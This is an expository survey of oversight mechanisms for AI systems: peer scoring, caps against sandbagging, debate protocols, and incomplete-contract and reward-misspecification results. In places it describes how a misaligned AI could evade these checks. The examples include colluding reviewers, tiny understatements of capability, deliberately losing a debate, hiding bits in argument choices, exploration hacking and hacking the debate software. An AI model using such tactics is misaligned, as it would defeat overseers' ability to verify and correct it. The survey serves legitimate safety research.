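An overseer can also compare the reports of several agents. Suppose two AI reviewers each look for signs of danger in a software release, which is safe half the time. If it is safe, both see a good sign. If it is unsafe, one of them, chosen at random, sees a bad sign. Both reviewers want every release approved, while the overseer wants only safe ones approved.

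A reviewer that sees a good sign assigns a 2/3 probability that the other reviewer also saw one, while a reviewer that sees a bad sign is certain that the other saw a good one. The overseer can therefore score each report by how well it predicts the other report.

| A reviewer's report | Score if the other reports a good sign | Score if the other reports a bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Good sign | 7/9 | 1/9 |
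| Bad sign | 1 | −1 |

If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer that saw a good sign expects 5/9 from reporting it and 1/3 from lying. A reviewer that saw a bad sign expects 1 from reporting it and 7/9 from lying. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases. The overseer then adjusts the rewards to cancel the reviewers' preference for approving and forbids every action except the recommended one.

Bergemann and colleagues show that this method can support any rule the agents can physically carry out, if there are finitely many types and each has different beliefs about the other agents. Because the overseer loses nothing by awarding points, it can scale up the scores until they outweigh any gain from lying. But the overseer must know each type's beliefs and what each type gains from every action.

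The method doesn't protect against collusion. If both reviewers agree to report a good sign every time, each scores 7/9, more than the average of 2/3 they would get by being honest. They would need some way to enforce this agreement, because each could gain by breaking it. They wouldn't need enforcement if one always reported a good sign and the other always reported a bad one, because neither could gain by changing its report alone. The overseer would then learn nothing from their reports.

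Peer scores also work poorly against small lies. Tian shows that if types vary continuously, halving a small lie can halve the gain from it while cutting the penalty to a quarter. For example, if a lie of size h brings a gain of h and a penalty of 100h², the penalty is ten times the gain when h is 0.1, but only a tenth of the gain when h is 0.001. Raising the penalty only makes the profitable lies smaller. An AI that can understate its abilities by tiny amounts can therefore still gain from doing so.

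Bergemann and his co-authors also describe a scheme that ties two agents' rewards to the difference between their actions. If the overseer knows that the agents' biases are equal and opposite, the scheme reduces to a penalty for disagreement. For biases of 0.3 and −0.3, a penalty of 4.5 times the squared difference brings both actions within 0.03 of θ, and a larger penalty brings them closer.

The scheme depends on knowing how the biases are related. If they were 0.3 and 0.1, the same penalty would draw both actions towards θ + 0.2. Two copies of one model would probably share a bias, in which case they would never disagree and the penalty would change nothing. Bergemann and colleagues can handle other relations between the biases, but only if the overseer knows the relation and the biases move in opposite directions.

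Agents can also compete for future work. In an example by Tian, two agents compete for one deployment worth 1 to each. Each has an even chance if they perform equally well, and an agent's chance rises at a rate of 0.4 as it outperforms the other. If performing at level a reduces an agent's payoff by a²/2 and neither agent discounts the future, each performs at level 0.4 and expects a net payoff of 0.42. If both agreed to do nothing, each would still have an even chance and expect 0.5.

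### What these results require as action sets grow

In the general framework, the overseer has a complete, finite list of possible actions. In most of the examples, the actions are numbers on a line, so there are infinitely many, but the overseer still knows them all and what each would do.

| Result | What the overseer knows about actions | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Test for achievable policies | Every action and its value to each type | Everything the policy doesn't assign |
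| Caps for models that may sandbag | All actions lie on one line, and capability sets the upper limit | Everything above the cap |
| Menu for the monitor | All actions lie on one line | Everything outside the range from 0 to 1, except two extreme actions |
| Peer scores | Every action and its value to each type | Everything except the recommended action |
| Linked rewards | All actions lie on one line, and the rewards respond to both agents' actions | Nothing |

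These results can cover an agent that turns out to have a listed action the overseer thought it probably lacked, as long as the overseer included agents with that action among the types it considered possible. The sandbagging result, for example, allows for a range of capabilities.

An overseer can block unlisted actions with a general ban if it can recognise exactly what it has permitted. For example, if it permits five commands and blocks everything else, it also blocks a sixth command that nobody has thought of. But in the earlier coding example, an honest fix and a look-up table of the six test answers are both edits to the program, so permission to edit the program allows both. In the framework they would be separate actions, and the overseer could reward the fix and forbid the table. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that when actions are measured coarsely, the reward schedule cannot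 reflect some important differences between them.

An unlisted action can also undermine rewards without breaking any ban. The peer-scoring scheme cancels the agents' private gains from each action, but the overseer can't cancel a gain it doesn't know about. A cap helps only if the dangerous actions are the ones above it, so it doesn't stop a harmful action that uses little money or few permissions.

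The infinite penalty may not be infinite in practice if the agent can act on the mechanism itself. For example, a ban doesn't bind a system that can restore its own access. Tian's framework doesn't consider such escapes, because it assumes that the agent acts only where its capability and its authorisation overlap. It does allow for actions that the overseer may never see, with rewards that depend on public outcomes. The overseer can't directly penalise a hidden action, so it has to withhold the permission or rely on what the action reveals.

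Bergemann and colleagues leave robustness to unknown actions, protection against collusion and a full treatment of dynamics to later work. In principle, their framework can represent a long task as a single choice among sequences of steps. But an agent with 10 options at each of 20 steps can choose among 10²⁰ sequences, which makes it hard to find the best mechanism.

Tian develops the dynamic theory, in which an agent's current behaviour affects its later permissions, and extends the revelation principle to it. An agent can lie, use the permissions it gains, and plan further lies around the results, so the overseer must make honesty and obedience better for the agent than any such plan.

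One application gives a reason to extend an AI's autonomy in stages. Only the AI knows how much it values control, and it gives up reward in exchange for control. If the overseer gives less control to AIs that value it less, the others have less reason to understate how much they value it, so the overseer can require them to give up more reward. This reason to hold back control weakens as the AI's initial private information becomes less relevant to how much it values control later. If half of any initial difference carries over from each period to the next, this part of the restriction also halves each period. Total control may still rise and fall for other reasons. The possible actions in each period remain fixed in advance.

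### Taking advice without handing over the decision

An overseer can avoid some of these problems by acting itself and using the AI only as an adviser. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a doctor who asks an AI which patients need a risky treatment. The AI may want to help or to do as much harm as possible, and the doctor can't tell which. Correct treatment is worth 1, unnecessary treatment −1, and no treatment 0.

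Suppose the doctor knows that 40 per cent of patients need treatment, and gives the AI an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this. The doctor earns 0.4 per patient in the population. In the worst case, the AI claims that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This is consistent with the known 40 per cent, so the doctor can't detect the lie. The doctor treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient in the population.

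The doctor can limit the damage by choosing what the AI sees. Suppose 25 per cent of patients need treatment, and the attribute the AI sees separates 1 per cent of all patients from the rest. The AI can persuade the doctor to treat the small group, but not the other 99 per cent, because at most 25 in 99 of them could need treatment. The largest possible loss and the largest possible gain are therefore both 0.01. Both rise if the doctor reveals attributes that identify larger groups.

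This protection is weaker when about half of patients need treatment, because the AI can then argue for treating either group. Fudenberg and Liang still recommend that a doctor who grows more worried about the worst case withdraw trust from these evenly balanced groups last, because advice adds less where the right decision is already fairly clear. Tian writes that *Robust Trust*, a 2026 working paper by Dworczak and Smolin, also studies decisions based on advice from a possibly misaligned source.

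The limit of 0.01 covers every lie the AI could tell, however capable it is, so the doctor doesn't need a list of possible lies. But the doctor must have accurate records of how many patients need treatment and who has the attribute, and the AI must be able to affect patients only through its advice. If the AI can order the treatment itself or alter the records, the size of the group no longer limits the harm.

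## Theory: debate and proof systems that must withstand every argument

The doctor in Fudenberg and Liang's model could limit the harm from any lie an AI might tell, but only by limiting what the AI could influence. Computer scientists have studied how to check claims made by a more capable party. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover. The proof system is complete if an honest prover can get true claims accepted. It is sound if no prover, whatever its strategy, can get a false claim accepted except with small probability.

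### Twenty coin flips

Suppose an AI claims that two audio recordings differ, although they sound the same to the overseer. The overseer secretly flips a coin, plays the first recording for heads or the second for tails, and asks the AI which one it was. If the recordings differ and the AI can tell them apart, it always answers correctly. If they are identical, the sound carries no information about the coin, so every strategy is right half the time. An AI making a false claim therefore answers correctly in all of 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million.

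The overseer could instead train a checker on known false arguments. Even if the checker rejects 999 out of 1,000 of them, a prover that finds an argument it wrongly accepts can use that argument every time. Running the checker 20 times doesn't help if it gives the same verdict each time, and a more capable prover can search through more arguments. Capability gives no such advantage in the recordings test, because the limit of one half comes from the coin rather than from a list of tricks. But the coin must stay secret, because an AI that can see it passes every round.

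*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) distinguishes proof systems with statistical soundness, which holds against provers with unlimited computing power, from those with computational soundness, which holds only against provers with a feasible amount. Computational soundness typically depends on some problem being too hard to solve, such as breaking a code, so a capable enough AI could defeat it.

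The classic interactive proofs also require an exact mathematical description of the computation. An overseer who wants to know whether a contract is sound can only ask people about it. Researchers call such a source of answers an oracle, meaning that the verifier can question it but can't inspect how it works. Chen, Kalai and Xi cite a proof that no single-prover system can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle. For example, suppose a conclusion depends on whether the number of "yes" answers to 1,000 questions is even or odd. One wrong answer reverses the conclusion, so the verifier has to check them all. A second AI that knows the answers could spare the verifier this work by pointing to the wrong one.

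### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater, the claimant, says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The other, the challenger, asks for the count in each half. The claimant might say 15 below 50, which is true, and 11 from 50 to 99, which is one too many. The challenger picks the second half, the claimant splits it again, and so on until the claimant has to say that a single composite number, perhaps 91, is prime. The judge then needs to check only that 91 is 7 × 13. Seven splits are enough for 100 numbers,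 and 20 for a million.

Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in the class PSPACE, there is an efficient judge who reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. A judge who only checks one AI's proposed solution can handle only the class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check.

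The theorem assumes a judge who makes no errors and debaters with unlimited computing power. For real systems, the proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as an empirical question. The 2026 paper *Debate is efficient with your time* studies the smallest number of bits of a debate that a judge must read to decide correctly.

### Flaws that neither side can find

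The challenger in the prime-counting example knows which half contains the error. But suppose the question is whether a certain product of two very large primes is itself prime. Standard tests quickly show that it isn't, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find its factors efficiently. A dishonest claimant can divide the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. If the challenger picks a range at random in each round and the claimant divides it into ten again, the challenger has a one in a million chance of still being on the false claim after six rounds.

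This is an obfuscated argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano consider the factoring example too simple to be a real threat, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They are more concerned about debates between people on physics questions, where dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

In their general method for doing this, the dishonest debater repeatedly adds a claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is less than 1 in 1,000. The argument therefore almost certainly contains a flaw, but the debater doesn't know where it is.

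The judge can't reject every long argument that depends on all its steps, because honest arguments can look the same as flawed ones. In both cases, one debater says the steps are probably all correct, and the other says there is probably a flaw somewhere. Random checks rarely find the flaw. If one step in 1,000 is false, checking ten steps finds it 1 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify.

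### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to make the claimant write out every step, so it can't hide a flaw by leaving the details for later. The challenger reads all the steps and points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that if the reasoning has T steps, the honest debater can win with computing time roughly proportional to T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human answers the judge needs doesn't grow with T.

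The method also works when people sometimes disagree. In one example, an AI reviews research on caffeine and learning and has to exclude studies with clear flaws. The claimant might say that a person would call a particular study flawed with probability 3/4. If the challenger objects, the overseer asks many people and checks whether about three quarters call the study flawed.

However, small errors in these probabilities can add up, so the theorem requires a limit K on how sensitive the reasoning is. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than K points. Under this condition, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and the majority result of 101 independent debates is right about 98 per cent of the time.

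The number of human answers grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is well below the square root of T, which is 1,000 for an argument with a million steps. Even with K equal to 1, the constants in the published protocol require millions of answers, although a practical version might need fewer.

The main limitation is that the claimant must be able to write an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. An AI may know something through experience or pattern recognition without having such an argument.

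### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the argument short by no longer requiring the challenger to find the flaw. A prover divides its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim, and a human judges the last one.

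Suppose the prover makes ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator reports that exactly one is false, which gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim at random and challenges the estimate as too low, it gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the prover gains nothing from obfuscation.

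But the estimator can give the same estimates when all ten claims are true. It is then wrong about the conclusion but only 10 percentage points off on each claim. With 100 claims, it would be only 1 point off on each. The protocol therefore requires true arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten claims has a ρ of 10. If a conclusion requires only a majority of studies, and two thirds support it, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse it.

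With d levels of smaller claims, the main theorem has two parts:

- An honest prover with a stable argument, and the ability to answer every smaller claim in it, has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator.
- For every prover, there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to at most its share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest prover earns at least 1/256. A prover that answers only 60 per cent of questions correctly earns at most 0.6/256 plus η on average against a suitable estimator. The protocol makes this small difference detectable by increasing the rewards at each level. An estimator that lies must eventually contradict itself or the human judge, and the prover then gains more than it lost earlier.

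The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. That term is 64 when q is 2 and over a billion when q is 10. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs one using the true answers, which the overseer doesn't have, so training would have to find the estimator another way.

The guarantee is also weaker than a dominant-strategy guarantee. It treats the prover as the leader in a Stackelberg game, so an estimator that works against one prover may fail against another. If a new model brings new arguments, the overseer needs a new estimator. The guarantee holds only on average across questions, so the prover may still win with a false answer to some.

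A mathematical guarantee can also fail because its proof is wrong. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which used a different definition of stability.

### Sampling the argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. The claimant divides its claim into parts and says which are true. If the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those parts, the claimant loses at once. Otherwise, the challenger picks one part at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part.

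Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and the claimant says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 do not. A paper picked at random from the 66 will be one of these at least a quarter of the time. If the claimant had said that 50 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the conclusion, so the challenger could win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors.

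With three levels of this kind, each debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64, so 293 debates expose it at least 99 per cent of the time. Each debate ends with one human answer. Checking every paper at every level would take 99³, or about 970,000, answers. The challenger doesn't need to know which papers are false, so the claimant gains nothing by hiding the flaw from both sides.

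Li and colleagues show that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, and that the guarantee applies to each question separately. They also prove that no method can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. If every step has a ρ of at least 4, any method that is right 99 per cent of the time needs at least 63 human answers in this case. An argument whose parts are all essential, such as a long mathematical proof, still takes a lot of work to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking such proofs with software.

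| Method | What the honest side can beat | What the argument must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Any opponent, if the honest side has unlimited computing power | Solvable with moderate memory |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Any opponent | Written out in full and checkable by people |
| Prover-estimator debate | An honest prover can beat any estimator; each dishonest prover has an estimator that can beat it on average | Stable, if the claim is true |
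| Sampling the argument | Any opponent, with enough repetition | Stable, and the claimant must be able to answer every part |

Chen, Kalai and Xi show that a stable argument can sometimes make the second debater unnecessary. Suppose a conclusion would stay the same even if 10 per cent of the human answers behind it changed. A false conclusion then needs more than 10 per cent of the answers to be wrong, and 44 random checks will miss every wrong answer less than 1 per cent of the time. The remaining debater, called the prover, must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check, so the protocols use checksums, which are short summaries of the answers, to stop it from changing them later.

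### Debaters that act only through messages

In all these proofs, a strategy is a rule for choosing the next message. A new argument, however clever, is still a message, so the guarantees cover it. They don't cover actions on the mechanism itself, such as altering the judge's verdict, reading a secret random draw or taking over the computer running the debate.

Irving and colleagues write that a strong AI could hack the debate software so that the game is no longer zero-sum and both debaters win forever, or might persuade the judge to do something dangerous. They argue that the opponent can win by exposing the attempt, and that short statements make it harder to manipulate a person. But exposing a hack wins the debate only while the judge still controls the result. The opponent also has no reason to expose a hack that would let both debaters win forever.

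In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) rely on security measures for a hypothetical AI that does research for its developer. One copy answers questions but can't run code, while another works in an offline data centre that the developers reset after, for example, 12 hours. If these restrictions work, which the debate theorem doesn't show, the AI can affect the outside world only through the information it sends out.

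*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that honest, permitted statements can also do harm by disclosing information the overseer did not want disclosed. For example, a debater with 1,024 equally acceptable ways to divide a claim can hide 10 bits of information in its choice.

### Judges who make mistakes

In the theorems that use an oracle, human answers define what is true, so the theorems can guarantee at most that a debate reaches the conclusion people would reach by checking everything. If people consistently answer some question wrongly, a debater can win by steering the debate towards that question.

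Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, and avoiding questions that people judge badly. If five judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time, but a majority vote doesn't correct a bias that all the judges share. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate can work when the judge is consistently wrong about some questions.

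Even rare random mistakes by the judge can lead the overseer to reject honest claims. Suppose the overseer in the example with three levels rejects a claim as soon as the claimant loses one of the 293 debates. If the judge wrongly rules against an honest claimant 1 per cent of the time, the claimant wins all 293 only about 5 per cent of the time. The overseer would have to allow some losses and hold more debates, or ask several people each question.

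### Debaters that cooperate

The proofs also assume that the challenger tries to win. In a zero-sum game, no agreement can raise both debaters' scores, whereas two bidders in an auction can both gain by colluding. Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both debaters whenever they appear honest, because both could then earn the reward by telling consistent lies.

This reply assumes that the debaters try only to maximize their own scores. Two copies of a misaligned model might both aim to get a false answer accepted, and the challenger could then lose on purpose. Using copies of one model makes the debaters equally strong, but it may also make it easier for them to cooperate. The single-prover systems avoid this problem, and the protocol from Li and colleagues might too, because an ordinary program could calculate the challenger's probabilities and make the random choices. The overseer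 would then need to trust the program and keep those choices secret, but would not need a second AI that tries to win.

### Training that finds the right strategy

A proof that honesty is the best strategy doesn't show that training will produce honesty. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee is that a winning strategy exists, and argues that learning should be central to this research.

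Irving and colleagues describe one way training could fail. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and one starts lying again. Training against earlier versions of the opponent may help. Similar methods have produced strong players of games such as Go, but no theory guarantees that this approach will work for debate. Li and colleagues expect their protocol to make training more stable because the best strategy no longer depends on the opponent.

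A model might also interfere with its training by exploration hacking, which means avoiding strategies that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues suggest continuing to train the estimator while keeping the prover fixed. If the prover's reward barely falls, the estimator probably wasn't holding back a much better reply. But the extra training may not reveal such a reply if the estimator still refuses to try it, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

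Even successful training would leave some errors. An AI with a 1 per cent error rate gets about 100 of every 10,000 decisions wrong, and a misaligned AI might choose which ones. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their argument to settings where a few bad decisions can do little damage, and propose that developers keep training the AI during use so that its error rate doesn't rise. They don't think a developer could yet make a strong safety case this way.

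## Theory: harm that the overseer does not measure or cannot describe

Debate helps an overseer only with the questions it thinks to ask. For example, an overseer might ask whether a program works but not whether it leaks customers' data. Carroll's contracts have a similar gap, because their guarantee holds only if the overseer measures everything it values. If the overseer measures only some of what it values, rewarding that part can do more harm than offering no reward.

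### Rewarding one task out of two

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies a result that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. Most jobs include some tasks that are easier to measure than others, and rewarding those tasks draws effort away from the rest. If a teacher's pay depends on test scores, the teacher spends more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to recommend repairs that customers don't need.

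Suppose a coding agent will work for 6 hours without any reward and divide the time however the overseer asks. The overseer wants code that is correct and secure, and values the result at the hours spent on correctness multiplied by the hours spent on security. Three hours on each gives 3 × 3 = 9. The overseer can measure only correctness, and starts to reward it. The agent then works 10 hours, all on correctness, and the result is worth 10 × 0 = 0.

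In this example even a tiny reward shifts all the agent's effort to the rewarded task, because the agent doesn't otherwise care how it divides its time. An agent with some preference for secure code would keep working on security under a small reward, but not under a large one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car whose designers can reward speed precisely but cooperative driving only unreliably. The designers may need to reward speed less strongly than they could.

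They also suggest using broader measures. A system that tags photographs on a social network could earn rewards for the network's size and advertising revenue, and lose them for bad publicity. An offensive tag would then reduce its reward more than an ordinary mistake would. But this helps only with harms that eventually affect those measures.

### Contracts with gaps

A complete contract specifies the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such contracts are usually impossible to write, and that, for much the same reasons, designers cannot write complete reward functions for AI systems. People can't think of every situation, each extra rule takes work, and some things are impossible to describe or verify. People may also leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later.

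One of their examples, taken from earlier work on AI safety, is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks the vase over, because its reward doesn't depend on vases. Law and custom fill the gaps in human contracts, so a human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase, expecting otherwise to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed.

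Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need a similar source of outside norms. A fixed rule such as "change as little as possible" would not be enough. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, the robot should break the vase if it has to. But that might change if the patients believed the vase was sacred and that breaking it would hinder their recovery.

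But the human worker knows the norm and also expects a penalty for breaking it. An AI system that can predict what a court would decide still needs a reason to comply. If that reason is a penalty from the overseer, the overseer must notice the broken vase.

### How far an incomplete measure can reduce value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask how much harm an incomplete reward can do. In their model, people value L attributes of the world, but the robot's reward depends on only J of them (J < L). More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The robot increases the rewarded attributes as far as it can.

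They illustrate this with a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but reward the system only for the first two. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. Whichever two attributes the designers choose to reward, total value eventually drops below its starting level.

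For example, suppose total value is the sum of watch time, x, and well-being, y. The system can reach any x, but the highest well-being it can then achieve is y = 20 − x²/10, so each extra unit of watch time lowers that maximum by more than the last.

| Watch time | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | −20 | 0 |
| 30 | −70 | −40 |

Total value is highest at x = 5, but a system rewarded for watch time continues past that point. If well-being cannot fall below 0, the system stops when watch time and total value are both about 14. If well-being can fall to −70, the system stops when total value is −40.

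Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a robot optimizing any incomplete measure eventually drives total value below any level u, however low, if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. More exactly, for every u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Second, at least one unmeasured attribute must be able to fall far enough.

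If u = 0, for example, watch time among the states worth at least 0 is highest at x = 20. From there the system can still gain a little watch time by giving up some well-being, so it can reach states with more than 20 units of watch time, all of which are worth less than 0. The same argument works for any other value of u.

The compactness condition rules out trades that remain worthwhile however far they are taken. If each unit of watch time reduced well-being by half a unit, x units of watch time would give a total value of 20 + x/2, and more watch time would always be better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that without compactness, the guarantee of unlimited loss fails for at least some incomplete measures.

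The most doubtful assumption is that lowering an unmeasured attribute always raises a measured one. People's time is limited, so at some point making them less happy no longer increases watch time. If watch time in the example can't exceed 24, the system gains nothing by pushing total value below −13.6. A coding agent also gains nothing on its tests by deleting a customer database. But the assumption becomes more plausible as the action set grows, because new actions can create new trade-offs. Once the agent can free disk space to run its tests faster, deleting the database may become useful to it.

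A measure can also fail by including something that is only a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows that even a small reward for the means can cause severe misalignment.<br>

In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent that reaches its real goal must then spend a long time away from both the goal and the means of reaching it. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 100 for finishing a project but then needs 100 days to raise funds for the next one, so it averages about 1 a day. If the designer also gives it a reward of 2 for each day it holds enough funds to start, the agent does better by keeping the money and never starting.

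### Limiting side effects and updating the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to have the robot leave every unmeasured attribute unchanged. Any increase in reward is then an increase in total value, provided the reward values the measured attributes correctly. But the robot has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it.

The other is to keep changing the reward. At each stage, the overseer rewards the attributes that add the most value for the resources they use. In the watch-time example, it would reward watch time when x is below 5 and well-being when x is above 5. Total value then rises, as long as the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for the overseer to react, and doesn't stop the overseer from changing the reward. If the robot might waste resources, it could ruin one attribute for a tiny gain in another. Switching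 it off immediately then gives the best worst-case outcome.

Updating also requires the overseer to recognise when an attribute has become important and then reward it. So updating helps an overseer that can't reward everything at once, but not one that can never measure a particular harm.

### Contracts written in payoffs

An overseer that can't describe future actions may still know what they could be worth. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, show that this knowledge can be enough to write an optimal contract. Suppose a buyer will need a good worth 100, but neither side yet knows which good. They can agree that the seller will name a good later, and that the buyer will either accept it for just under 100 or reject it and pay nothing. The seller then does best by naming the right good, even though the contract never describes it.

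Their general mechanism has a proposer and a challenger. The two sign a contract that selects an outcome according to what each option is worth to them. When they learn which actions are possible, the proposer lists the actions and states what each is worth to both sides. The challenger can accept the list or dispute it in three ways:

- If the proposer omitted a possible action or included an impossible one, the challenger points this out. A court checks, and the proposer pays a large fine.
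- If the proposer lied about what an action is worth to itself, the challenger offers it a choice between that action and money. Suppose the proposer claims 50 but the truth is 70. Offered the action or 60, it prefers the action, which exposes the lie. If 50 were true, it would take the money, and the challenger would pay a fine for a false accusation.
- If the proposer lied about what the actions are worth to the challenger, the challenger states its own values. The proposer can test those in the same way.

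If the fines are large enough, the proposer tells the truth and the challenger accepts. In a simpler version, the proposer names only one action, and the threat of the full procedure deters it from lying.

The parties must be able to foresee the possible payoffs and their probabilities. Their contract must also be "welfare-neutral", meaning two situations with equivalent payoffs lead to equivalent results. Suppose a widget is blue if the worker made an effort and red otherwise, and its colour affects nobody's payoff. The parties can reward effort by agreeing to pay for blue widgets, but only if they foresaw the colours. Once the widget exists, a worker who made no effort wants the money just as much as one who did, so the procedure gives both the same result.

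This exception matters for oversight because an overseer often relies on evidence that has no value in itself. An overseer that can't foresee what traces misconduct would leave in a log can't specify a penalty for those traces in advance. Maskin and Tirole point out that the standard model of a principal who pays an agent according to profit also violates welfare neutrality, so their theorem doesn't remove the need to describe performance measures beforehand.

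The mechanism also assumes that both sides eventually know which actions are possible and what each is worth. An overseer can't challenge an AI system for omitting an action that only the system knows about.

### Renegotiation and unforeseen payoffs

Economists have also objected that the parties might rewrite the contract. After a failed challenge, the challenger must pay a fine to a third party. Both sides would rather cancel the payment and share the money. If the proposer expects a share, it may deliberately make a valid challenge fail, and the threat of a challenge then no longer keeps it honest.

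Maskin and Tirole reply that the parties could register the contract publicly and agree that anyone who reveals a second contract collects a large penalty from the other side. They also propose random fines between the parties, such as giving the challenger an equal chance of paying or receiving 1,000. Because these payments average zero, they don't affect a proposer who is indifferent to risk, but they hurt a challenger who dislikes it. If the fines are large and the parties are at least slightly averse to risk, the mechanism can survive renegotiation, provided the contract meets a stronger form of welfare neutrality. Oliver Hart and John Moore responded to the criticism in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), with a model meant to give the idea of incomplete contracts a rigorous basis.

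An overseer may not foresee the payoffs, which is a harder problem. People who can calculate every possible payoff can often write an effective contract even when they can't describe the actions involved, and Maskin and Tirole regard this theorem as a reason to develop theories of less than fully rational parties. An overseer that has never imagined a coding agent attacking another company assigns no payoff or probability to that event.

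### Overseers that do not suspect anything

Carroll's overseer allows for actions it has never heard of, but an unaware overseer believes its list of the agent's possible actions is complete, so it sees no reason to choose a more cautious contract.

*Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) defines unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Suppose an engineer tells an aircraft buyer that a mathematical result may or may not make it possible to build a plane that radar can hardly detect. The statement rules nothing out, so it gives the buyer no information, but the buyer can now ask a manufacturer about such a plane and draw conclusions if the manufacturer refuses to answer.

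People who know more may have reasons to keep quiet. Francetich and Schipper (2020), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who is unaware of events that affect a supplier's costs. Only some types of supplier gain by telling the buyer about these events before the buyer offers a menu of contracts, so the buyer learns something about the supplier from the disclosure itself.

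Even an auction with a dominant strategy can fail in this situation. In an example from Pram and Schipper, an item is worth 2 to one bidder. A second bidder thinks the item is worth 1, but would value it at 3 after learning about a feature that only the first bidder has noticed. In a second-price auction, both bid what they believe the item is worth to them, so the first bidder wins, pays 1 and gains 1. If the first bidder had mentioned the feature, the second would have bid 3 and won. The first bidder therefore stays silent, and the item goes to the wrong bidder even though both bids are honest.

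Pram and Schipper add a stage in which participants share what they know. Each participant describes its costs or values in as much detail as it can. A mediator combines the features they mention into one list and shares it with everyone. The participants then extend their reports to cover the new features. When nobody has anything to add, the mechanism chooses the most valuable outcome and sets payments as in a VCG auction. It also pays a bonus if one participant was the first to reveal everything in the combined list.

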